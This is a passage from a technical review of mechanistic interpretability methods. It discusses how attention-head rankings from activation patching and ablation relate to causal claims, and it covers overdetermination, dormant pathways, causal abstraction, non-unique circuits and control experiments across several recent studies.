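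In the model, effects add, and any interaction becomes part of the noise, ε. But the estimates still differ from single-head scores, because each one averages a head's effect over many states of the other heads. A backup head's estimate can be higher because some masks also remove the head it backs up. Masks rarely remove every head in a larger group, though. If each mask removes 10% of the heads, all three IOI name movers will be missing from one mask in a thousand.

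The lists of top heads are less stable than the drops in accuracy. With 300 masks on the maths task, the method found on average 53% of the top five heads from single-head scoring. Bair and colleagues attribute this to two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, which cause most of the drop (35 points), so the other three places on the list matter little. They also compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions explicitly. Ablating the five heads their method found with 300 evaluations over the whole model reduced maths accuracy by 41.1 points, against 41.9 for ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations over three layers. Modelling interactions brought no clear benefit here, although the original ProxySPEX experiments used ten times as many evaluations.

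Finding heads that an ability needs is also easier than finding all the heads that produce it. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fit all heads jointly, without assuming that their effects add. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and use gradient descent to find the gates that let the model best predict the right text. An irrelevant head's gate could end up anywhere, so they then continue the fit twice from the same starting point, once with a gentle push towards 1 and once with a gentle push towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high when pushed towards 0, interfering if its gate stays low when pushed towards 1, and irrelevant if its gate moves with the push.

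They applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. The table shows the percentage of heads that counted as facilitating, as a range across the four models.

| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Maths | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

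Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation between these sets may instead come from the fitting, since gradient descent can stop at different solutions of similar quality. The gates also rescale the whole model to suit the task, so a set that is sufficient after this tuning may not be the one the unmodified model uses.

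In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads with a high average indirect effect on Todd and colleagues' tasks also tended to have high facilitation scores. For this comparison, Nam and colleagues took each head's highest facilitation score over ten fits, because a head could look irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in another. On syntax, about 26% of heads are facilitating in a single fit on average, but hardly any are facilitating in all ten, so a list from one fit can be quite unrepresentative.

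## The argument from a ranked list to a causal locus

A ranking gives only the size of each head's effect, so concluding that the top heads are the causal locus of a behaviour requires further premises. Those premises depend on what "causal locus" means.

### Four meanings of "locus"

The locus of a behaviour could be any of these:

- a set of heads whose removal stops the behaviour
- a set of heads whose clean outputs are enough to produce the behaviour in a corrupted run
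- the place where the model computes the variable that decides the answer
- a convenient place to control the answer

These can be different heads even in a tiny model. Suppose a model answers questions like "Is 7 greater than 4?" with five heads. Head A compares the numbers and writes 1 if the first is greater and 0 if not. Heads B and C each copy A's result to the last token. Head G always writes 1, and head D always writes 0. The model answers "yes" if the following score is above 0.5, and "no" otherwise:

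Y = G × max(B, C) + D

The clean prompt is "Is 7 greater than 4?" and the corrupted prompt is "Is 4 greater than 7?".

| Head | Setting it to zero changes the clean answer | Its clean output restores "yes" in the corrupted run | It makes the comparison | Setting its output can force either answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no | no |
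| G | yes | no | no | no |
| D | no | no | no | yes |

Removing heads one at a time identifies A and G, while testing for sufficiency identifies A, B and C. Only A computes the comparison. A researcher who wants to control the answer could use A or D, although D does not affect any ordinary run. If an MLP made the comparison instead of A, no head would be the locus in the third sense, but B and C would still rank highest by PIE.

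### The four premises

In full, the argument from a top-K list to a locus goes like this:

1. Intervening on the listed heads changes the behaviour.
2. The change comes from what the heads carry about the behaviour, not from general disruption.
3. The heads compute that content rather than relay it.
4. No different set of heads does as well.

Therefore the list is the locus. Someone who just wants to control the model needs only premise 1. A claim about where the model computes something also needs premises 2 and 3. Calling the list *the* locus, rather than *a* locus, needs premise 4 as well.

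**Premise 1.** A researcher may have shown only that single heads move a score, not that the list changes the model's answers. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. If there are only two possible names and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. The paper it answers, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), defends the logit difference because several components often contribute to one signal. A component that moves the score halfway matters, since three like it would change the answer. This assumes that the three effects roughly add. Patching the whole list at once and counting changed answers tests premise 1 without that assumption.

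**Premise 2.** Damaging any part that the whole model relies on will change the behaviour, as setting G to zero does in the example. Patching between similar prompts is a good reply to this, because G's output is the same on both prompts and swapping it does nothing. Denoising is also hard to explain as damage, because a disrupted model is unlikely to produce the right name by accident. But a patched head can still carry over broad information about its source prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found this for a head in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed at first to carry a particular arithmetic operation.

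**Premise 3.** Every head transforms something it reads, so the line between computing and relaying can look arbitrary. A name mover copies "Mary", but it also selects which name to copy. According to Makelov and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads mostly signal whether to avoid the name in first or second position, and the name movers convert this positional signal into a name.

Once a researcher has specified a variable, a component computes it if the variable is present in what the component writes but not in what it reads. Wu and colleagues looked for a variable in GPT-2 small that encodes whether the repeated name in the IOI task comes first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in the activations so that patching along it changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. At the last token, patching had the predicted effect about 11% of the time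 in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of the layer's attention, and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. The attention heads in layer 8 therefore seem to add most of this information.

However, no single head in the layer scored above 0%, and the layer's two S-inhibition heads, L8H6 and L8H10, together scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many heads. Their measure counts only changed answers, so a head that moved the model part of the way to a different answer would also score 0%. Still, their results support the claim that layer 8's attention computes this much better than the claim that any one head does.

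**Premise 4.** GPT-2 small has about 770 trillion different sets of ten heads, so no one can check that every other set does worse. A removal test can still rule out many of them at once. A set is sufficient only if the model gives the right answer on the clean prompt when every head outside the set has its corrupted output. If corrupting the listed heads stops the behaviour, the remaining heads are not sufficient. Any sufficient set must then include at least one listed head, provided that giving more heads their clean outputs never hurts performance. On IOI, giving negative name movers their clean outputs can hurt performance, so the argument is suggestive but not conclusive.

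### The "correlational hotspot" objection

The heads in a ranked list are ordered by causal effect, so a sceptic who called the list a "correlational hotspot", meaning a group of heads whose activity merely goes along with the behaviour, would literally be wrong. A correlational study records activations over many prompts and checks whether they track the answer, which can mislead. Wu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Huang and colleagues on neurons in GPT-2 XL, where activations that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on tasks using that concept.

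With activation patching, every difference between the patched and unpatched runs results from the patch, so no hidden common cause can explain the change in the answer, and the effect is causal for the prompts tested. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, defends interventions on similar grounds, despite their problems. A researcher can set any activation in a neural network and run it again, whereas in a clinical trial it is hard to find out what would have happened otherwise.

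The objection is more serious if it means that a head has a real effect merely because it relays the answer or supports the model's processing in general. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to rule this out, but an effect size alone is not evidence for either premise.

It is also serious if it means the result may not extend beyond the tested prompts. Mueller imagines a component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which promote the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts, the two could have almost the same effect, and only more varied prompts would distinguish them.

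Mueller also found a possible real case in Pythia-70M, a small language model, while tracing how it continues numbered lists. The components were features, directions in the activations that tend to be easier to interpret than whole heads. Some features in the resulting circuit respond to numbered citations, which were common in the dataset, so these features may reflect the texts used rather than a general ability to continue lists. A list of heads found using prompts built on one template could have the same problem. Mueller recommends testing on held-out prompts that differ in controlled ways.

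### A relay that copies a finished answer

Suppose ten heads each compute a tenth of a signal, and one later head, the relay, copies the total to the last token. Patching the relay has the full effect of 1, while patching any one of the ten has an effect of 0.1. The relay therefore ranks first, and a list with K = 1 contains only the relay, which computes none of the signal. The scores are correct and premises 1 and 2 hold, but premise 3 is false. The relay is still a good place to block the behaviour, because it is a bottleneck. A single head that did all the computing would get the same score as the relay, so the ranking can't distinguish the two cases.

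Path patching can trace the relay's input back to its source, but a ranking by effect on the answer may leave that source out. Mueller explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, an early head in a model could determine what a listed head writes while also triggering something that cancels the effect on the answer. The early head would then score close to zero, even though a complete explanation of the listed head would have to include it.

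The numbered-list study in Pythia-70M began with a gap of this kind. An earlier circuit for the behaviour included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next number in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the output score instead of the logit difference. This revealed a chain of features for particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2.

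Following every such dependence would soon bring in most of the model, so a researcher has to stop somewhere. Mueller suggests prioritizing the components that most simplify the explanation. For someone who only wants to choose components to edit or prune, their effect on the answer may be enough.

### Two sufficient heads, and a backup

Mueller uses another philosophical example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have shattered it, the shattering is overdetermined. Neither throw was necessary, yet it seems wrong to say that neither caused the shattering. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage, in which overdetermining causes contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise, her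 throw preempts his.

Heads B and C in the yes-or-no model are a case of overdetermination. To turn it into preemption, put C in a later layer than B and let it copy A's result only if B writes 0. With effects measured on the score Y, the two cases look like this:

| | Corrupting one head in the clean run (NIE) | Restoring one head in the corrupted run (PIE) |
|---|---|---|
| B and C both active | B: 0, C: 0 | B: 1, C: 1 |
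| C active only if B writes 0 | B: 0, C: 0 | B: 1, C: 0 |

Noising finds neither head in either case. Denoising finds both heads when both are active, but it misses a backup, because the backup outputs 0 in both the clean and corrupted runs. Mueller says that simple ablation would reveal the main head in a case of preemption. That is true if the backup compensates for only part of the loss, or if the researcher measures the main head's direct effect, but a perfect backup reduces the main head's NIE to zero.

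Mueller recommends patching in both directions and also injecting high activations into inactive components. Setting C to 1 in the corrupted run would produce "yes", but C is not 1 in either original run, so the result shows what C could do rather than what it does. Corrupting B first and then testing C is safer, because C then becomes active by itself.

If B and C are each sufficient, the lists {B} and {C} are equally good, so premise 4 is false for both. The pair is a better candidate, since removing both heads stops the behaviour. If B has a backup, a list containing only B correctly identifies the head that delivers the answer on an ordinary run. But that list would mislead someone who wanted to stop the behaviour, because removing B alone changes nothing.

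It isn't clear how common the extreme cases are. Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add, so each remains detectable. Preemption is better documented, and Mueller gives the backup name movers in GPT-2 small as an example.

Mueller argues that a method's speed doesn't justify missing a few redundant heads, because models may represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the method would keep missing the same kinds of component. Effects in a network are matters of degree, but this doesn't help much, because a researcher who keeps the top K heads still makes a yes-or-no judgement about which heads are causes.

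### Dormant pathways

A patch can also change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this for subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, h is the activation in the current run and h' is the activation in the source run, the patched activation is

h + (v·h' − v·h) v.

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and outputs

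0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The number reaches the output only through h₃. The first unit, h₁, varies with x but isn't connected to the output. The second unit, h₂, is connected to the output but is dormant, since it is 0 for every input.

Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing h₃ gives the same output, but this patch does not change h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two runs determines the size of the patch, and part of the patch changes h₂, which affects the output.

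Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the layer-8 MLP to encode the order of the two names. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas replacing the MLP's entire activation increased the logit difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction trained in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They also found misleading directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that a successful patch needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned.

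Wu and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They see such patches as discoveries about how the network represents information, and they argue that the test also rejects correct explanations. In the simple network, h₃ is the obvious right answer, but dropping the part of the h₃ direction that the output weights map to zero leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output in the example is 1.8 instead of 5.

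That calculation doesn't rescale the remaining part to length 1, which patching along a direction requires. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse, but in this simple network it restores the full effect. It also restores the full effect for the misleading direction, because the output depends on only one direction in h. This network therefore can't show whether the test works.

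The GPT-2 results are more informative, but the two sides disagree about them too. Patching the MLP direction changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching each direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole residual stream (123.6%), so a trained direction can evidently exaggerate the contribution of a place that does matter. The paper also notes that a patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations, so checking for unusually large changes won't expose a dormant route.

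Ordinary head rankings avoid most of this problem, because replacing a whole activation with one from another run leaves h₂ dormant at its usual value of 0. Makelov and colleagues note that patching a whole component can't separate two parts of it that normally cancel. Patching can separate two heads, however. If the heads always write opposite vectors, their joint contribution is zero, but patching only one of them produces an effect. Makelov and colleagues think nearly exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, although partial cancellation between heads does occur, as with the negative name movers.

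Dormant routes also mean that a component can control a behaviour without being its locus in the other senses. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that editing a layer's weights could change a fact the model recalls even if the layer didn't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that such an edit can work through a dormant route. That may be fine for someone who wants to change the fact, but the edit's success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

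### Causal abstraction as a stricter standard

A ranked list names heads without saying what each one represents. Causal abstraction requires a complete hypothesis, in the form of a simpler model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two maps. One, τ, translates states of the network L into states of the simpler model H. The other, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i in the chosen set, the two models must agree:

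τ(result of running L after i) = result of running H after ω(i)

One example is a task with two pairs of items, where the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A simple hypothesis is that one variable represents whether the first pair matches, another represents whether the second pair does, and the answer comes from comparing the two.

Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher runs the network on an input where the first pair doesn't match, and patches the activations that supposedly represent the first variable into the original run. According to the hypothesis, the answer should now be "yes", since neither pair counts as matching. The researcher repeats this for other inputs and for the other variable, and reports how often the network gives the predicted answer. Wu and colleagues used this measure, called interchange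 intervention accuracy, to trace the name's position in layer 8.

This is a much harder standard to meet than a large indirect effect. A head can rank highly by moving the logit difference in any consistent way, whereas a hypothesis has to predict the model's answer after each swap. The standard also addresses premises 2 and 3 more directly, because the researcher has to say what the heads carry and how later parts of the model use it.

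Whole heads may be the wrong units for such a hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the matching task in which no set of neurons corresponded to the two variables. They found a correspondence only after rotating the activation space, so that each variable was a combination of many neurons. A search restricted to heads could similarly miss a variable spread over several of them.

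Allowing more flexible maps creates the opposite problem. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions on a network's size and layers, allowing any map means that every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept this broad notion of implementation but deny that every such mapping is a good explanation. They also want the hypothesis to predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by judging sameness, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. Ranking whole heads at least leaves little room for contrived maps, because the architecture fixes the units in advance.

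### Several explanations for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested premise 4 in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran each part of the network that connects inputs to output on its own, and found that 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly.

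They also looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also tried starting from the algorithm, taking two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's variables under patching. This didn't give a unique explanation either, because both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total.

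As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

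These numbers probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits counted as different if they differed by a single connection, so many of the 85 may be variations on a few designs. A circuit also only had to give the right answers on its own to qualify. Requiring that its removal from the full network stop the behaviour would probably exclude some circuits. The networks were tiny MLPs without attention heads. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

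Choosing the smallest circuit would not have broken the tie in these experiments, because neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation should be rejected in favour of a completely different one just because it has one more node. Another option is to accept more than one explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a model, two equally accurate lists of heads may both be acceptable.

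Giving up uniqueness means describing the top-ranked heads as "one set that meets the stated test" rather than "the locus". A researcher could also look for heads that belong to every successful set, since there is a stronger case that those are indispensable. But there may not be any. In the yes-or-no model, restoring either B or C alone produces the right answer, and those two sets have no head in common.

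## Control experiments and transfer to other prompts

Control experiments test whether a head with a large effect has the role a researcher attributes to it. The head may serve many other tasks, its effect may disappear on new prompts, or a bug may have made the researcher change something other than the intended head. Several recent studies find heads with real, repeatable effects, but the evidence that those heads have a specific role is much less consistent.

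### Ablating something other than one head

In each layer, GPT-2 small joins the 64-number vectors from its 12 heads end to end, then multiplies the result by the output projection W_O to get the 768 numbers that go into the residual stream. To remove one head, a researcher has to set its 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that set 64 of the 768 numbers to zero after multiplication by the output matrix. That multiplication mixes all 12 heads into each number, so the code removes a little of every head and leaves most of the intended head in place.

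For example, suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 3 and 1, and the output projection computes their sum and difference, giving (4, 2). Removing the first head gives (1, −1), and removing the second gives (3, 3). Setting the first number in (4, 2) to zero gives (0, 2), which matches neither.

Huang scored all 144 heads both ways on a copying task. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. On DistilGPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no head in common. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty code runs without errors and still produces a ranking. Huang's corrected code includes tests to check that the intervention changes only the requested head's numbers, and that the original output returns when the intervention is switched off.

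A null result can also occur because the ablation was never applied. In an early run for *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026), the ablation code had silently become detached from the model, and the results looked exactly like a genuine finding of no effect. Alam now checks before every run that the ablation measurably changes next-token probabilities and generated text.

### Why accuracy can hide an effect

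In Huang's copying task, the prompt is four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the right completion is the fourth word. GPT-2 small gets this right 99.5% of the time. For comparison, Huang used simple additions such as "Q: 7+5=", which the model never gets right.

Huang ranked heads by the log-probability of the right word because an ablation can lower that probability without changing accuracy. Accuracy can't fall if it is already 0%, and near 100% it falls only if the ablation makes some other word more likely than the right one. On the copying task, the mean log-probability of the right word is −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%. An ablation that lowers the log-probability by 0.41 nats reduces the probability to about 29%. That may still be higher than the probability of any other word, in which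 case the model gives the same answer.

The same thing happens in a larger model. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the IOI task on OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Ablating the five heads that most resembled S-inhibition heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still preferred the right name, though by a much smaller margin.

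An automatic score can also improve because ablation has damaged the model. Alam tested a method for finding "bias heads", which ranks heads by their outputs when a model gives biased answers. The test questions ask which of two social groups is, for example, more trustworthy, and an answer counts as unfair if it picks either group. Ablating one set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to lower the unfairness rate by 0.127, but 31% of the answers in that run were impossible to classify. Alam excluded the run, judging that the ablation had broken the model rather than made it fairer.

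### Selecting heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another

The top heads' scores in a noisy ranking are partly luck, so measuring their effects on the prompts used to select them overstates those effects. Huang split 200 copying prompts into two halves, chose the top five heads on one half and measured their effects on the other. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so luck mattered very little here. But every prompt used the same template, so this result doesn't show whether the heads matter for other kinds of copying. Huang also tried only one split.

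Mean ablation also requires prompts for computing the average. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a design with separate prompts for selecting the heads, building the replacement vectors and measuring the final effect. Otherwise, reusing names or sentence templates across stages could inflate the measured effect.

Leaving out a whole type of prompt when selecting heads is a harder test. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looks at four kinds of cue that can sway a model's answer, including a suggested answer and a distracting fact. The researchers selected heads using three kinds of cue, then patched those heads on prompts with the fourth. The recovery rate on the left-out cue was 0.81 to 0.98 in a Llama 3.1 model and 0.60 to 0.75 in Gemma 2 9B, while random sets of heads averaged 0.01 to 0.06. The top two heads in Llama and the top three in Gemma were the same whichever cue was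 left out. Each result rests on only 32 to 40 answers, but the gap from the random sets is far too large for the small sample to explain. This is good evidence that the heads' influence isn't tied to one kind of prompt.

### Random and layer-matched controls

A selected set of heads also needs to be compared with other heads. Huang's top five were L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10. The table gives the average drop in log-probability on the held-out copying prompts when Huang ablated one head at a time.

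| Heads | Mean drop (nats) | Range containing the middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| The selected five | 0.412 | – |
| 1,000 random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| 1,000 layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A layer-matched set takes the same number of heads from each layer as the selected list but excludes the selected heads. Some layers affect the output more than others, so a list could beat random heads merely by coming from an influential layer. None of the control sets reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 sets. The same comparisons on DistilGPT-2 also gave p = 0.001.

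These numbers are averages of single-head effects. Huang didn't ablate the five heads together, so the experiment doesn't test their combined effect. It also uses zero ablation, and some of the damage may occur because zero is an unnatural value for a head's output.

The copying task is a standard example of induction, so it is a little surprising that none of the four induction heads from the IOI circuit is on the list. Perhaps several induction heads can do the copying, so removing any one of them has little effect.

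Some studies compare the selected heads with only one random set, which can be very misleading. Alam ablated ten layer-matched random sets in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose unfairness rates without ablation were 0.762 and 0.708. With random heads ablated, the rate ranged from 0.641 to 1.000. A selected set that had no effect would appear to reduce unfairness if it were compared only with a random set that scored 1.000. Compared with all ten random sets, no set of heads that Alam tested reduced unfairness.

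Xu's results on OLMo 1B show a milder version of the problem. Ablating five heads that resemble S-inhibition heads lowered IOI accuracy by 32 percentage points. In an initial run, ablating random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, but over ten random sets, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Ablating the selected heads still lowered accuracy about five times as much, but the difference was smaller than the initial run suggested.

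Layer-matched controls work badly when the selected heads are in the first layer or two, where many heads do basic processing that the rest of the model depends on. When OLMo 1B had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, ablating five selected heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5. When the controls do this much damage, ablating even an important set of heads can't lower accuracy much further. Four of Huang's five heads are also in the first two layers, but the other heads there had small effects when ablated singly, so the comparison is still informative.

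Controls can be matched on output size as well as layer, since ablating a head with a larger output might do more damage whatever that output contains. *ObserverBench* (2026) searched for heads that retrieve a target value from a prompt, with a limit of two heads per layer, and compared the eight selected heads with controls matched in both ways. On 256 new prompts, ablating the selected heads lowered the model's preference for the right value much more than ablating the controls did. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also compares ablating the selected heads with ablating every head in their layers. If the selected heads are the important ones, ablating them alone should do nearly as much damage.

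### Effects on other tasks

A larger effect than random heads shows that the selected heads matter for the task, but they might matter for other tasks too. Huang measured specificity by subtracting each head's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. For the selected five, the difference was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). About 0.27 of the 0.41 nats lost on copying were therefore also lost on the additions, which are unrelated to copying.

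Huang then reran the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The heads still clearly beat both sets of controls on copying, but specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). So there is good evidence that these heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but hardly any that they are specific to it. In DistilGPT-2, however, specificity was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

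The additions are not an ideal comparison, because the model can't do them. A lower log-probability for the right sum might only mean the model has become worse at predicting that a number comes next. A task the model can do would give a clearer result, but Huang didn't try one.

A finding of no effect also needs a check, because the method might be unable to detect any effect. Alam's bias heads scored high on unfair answers but not on fair ones. As a positive control, Alam used the same scores to select heads with the opposite pattern. Fair answers in this test are mostly refusals to choose, and ablating these heads reliably stopped the model from refusing (p = 0.000027). The method can therefore find heads with a real effect in these models, which makes its failure to find bias heads more convincing.

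### Quirke's four kinds of evidence

Quirke ran a more demanding test of specificity, checking whether a head's activation carries a particular computation into another prompt. The test used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. Factual questions served as a control.

The study separates four properties that researchers often run together:

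- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages performance on the task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task or operation the prompt asks for.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after ablation, restoring the head's own activation at some token positions repairs the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

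Quirke did not rank heads by absolute indirect effect. The ranking used selective ablation damage, which is the drop in the right answer's log-probability on one task minus the largest drop on any other:

s(h) = damage on the target task − largest damage on another task

The top five heads for each model and task had a selective effect in 13 of 18 cases, counting the factual questions. In two more cases they also did substantial damage elsewhere, and in three they weren't selective.

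A classifier identified the type of task 76% to 93% of the time from the combined outputs of the top five heads, but random heads from the same layers were at least as informative. Information about the task is apparently available in many places, so being able to decode it from a selected head doesn't explain why that head matters.

Same-prompt repair is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Restoring a head's activation at every position would undo the ablation and repair all the damage, so only partial restoration is informative. Restoring only the prompt positions tests whether the head matters while the model processes the question, and restoring only the answer positions tests whether it matters while the model produces the answer.

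### Moving time addition into a subtraction prompt

The best-documented case is clock arithmetic in Qwen. Ablating the top five heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, and by at most 0.486 on any other task. When Quirke ablated only the top head, L0H0, restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions. The results so far fit the idea that L0H0 provides the information about which operation to perform.

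To test this, Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. For example, the source prompt might ask what time it is 3 hours after 5:00, and the target prompt 3 hours before 5:00. If L0H0 carries the instruction to add, the model should then favour 8:00 over 2:00. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer more than three times as likely.

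But Quirke also ran a same-computation control, in which both prompts require the same operation but differ in other ways. The patch had no new operation to transfer, yet the source answer rose by 1.338 nats. Other possible answers rose too, including some in the wrong format, so the patch evidently carried general information about the source prompt. This isn't very surprising, because the head is in the first layer and can read only the tokens, not the results of earlier computation.

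Without the control, the rise of 1.209 nats would have looked like a successful transfer. Other heads did no better:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

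A same-answer control uses two prompts that require different computations but have the same answer, so any effect can't come from the head transferring a different answer. In Mistral, on the comparison task, moving the top five heads' activations lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%. The same-answer control lowered it from 72.5% to 60.0%, so the patch seems to have disturbed the model rather than changed which comparison it made.

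A head's role can also look less specific when the measure changes. Ablating L23H12, the leading head for arithmetic in Qwen, mainly hurt arithmetic when the effect was measured by log-probability. But when Quirke let the model generate answers, ablating the head turned 9.2% of the arithmetic answers from right to wrong, and as many as 10.0% on another task. Quirke describes it as a head that supports the right answer while the model is writing it, rather than one that does arithmetic.

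### How far the negative results go

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Most of the transfer results are single estimates without confidence intervals, based on only 25 questions per task.

Transfer might also appear to fail because the method can't detect it. Quirke used two positive controls to test this. In the first, adding a function vector to Qwen raised its success rate on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't specify which comparison to make. The success rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

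For the second control, Quirke trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. Only one developed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream, so the method had nothing to find in the other two. In the model with the signal, an intervention overrode the prompt's instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control.

These controls show that the method can supply a missing instruction in a real model and override an existing one in a toy model. Neither shows that it can override an existing instruction in a real model, which the head transfers required. Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that some head carries a portable operation. The operation could also be spread over many heads and MLPs.

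A head that fails the transfer test may still do an essential step in the computation. The result of that step might be usable only alongside the rest of the original prompt's activations. The test is for the stronger claim that the head contains a reusable instruction.

### Symbolic reasoning heads in Llama 3 70B

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report more favourable evidence in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B short sequences that follow one of two rules. In an ABA sequence the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

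They proposed that three kinds of head do this in turn: symbol abstraction heads identify whether a word is acting as A or B, symbolic induction heads predict which of the two comes next, and retrieval heads look up the corresponding word.

The patching experiment for the first two kinds has something like a same-answer control built in. Here is an invented pair of prompts with the same design:

- "cat dog cat, sun hat sun, pen cup" follows ABA, so the answer is "pen".
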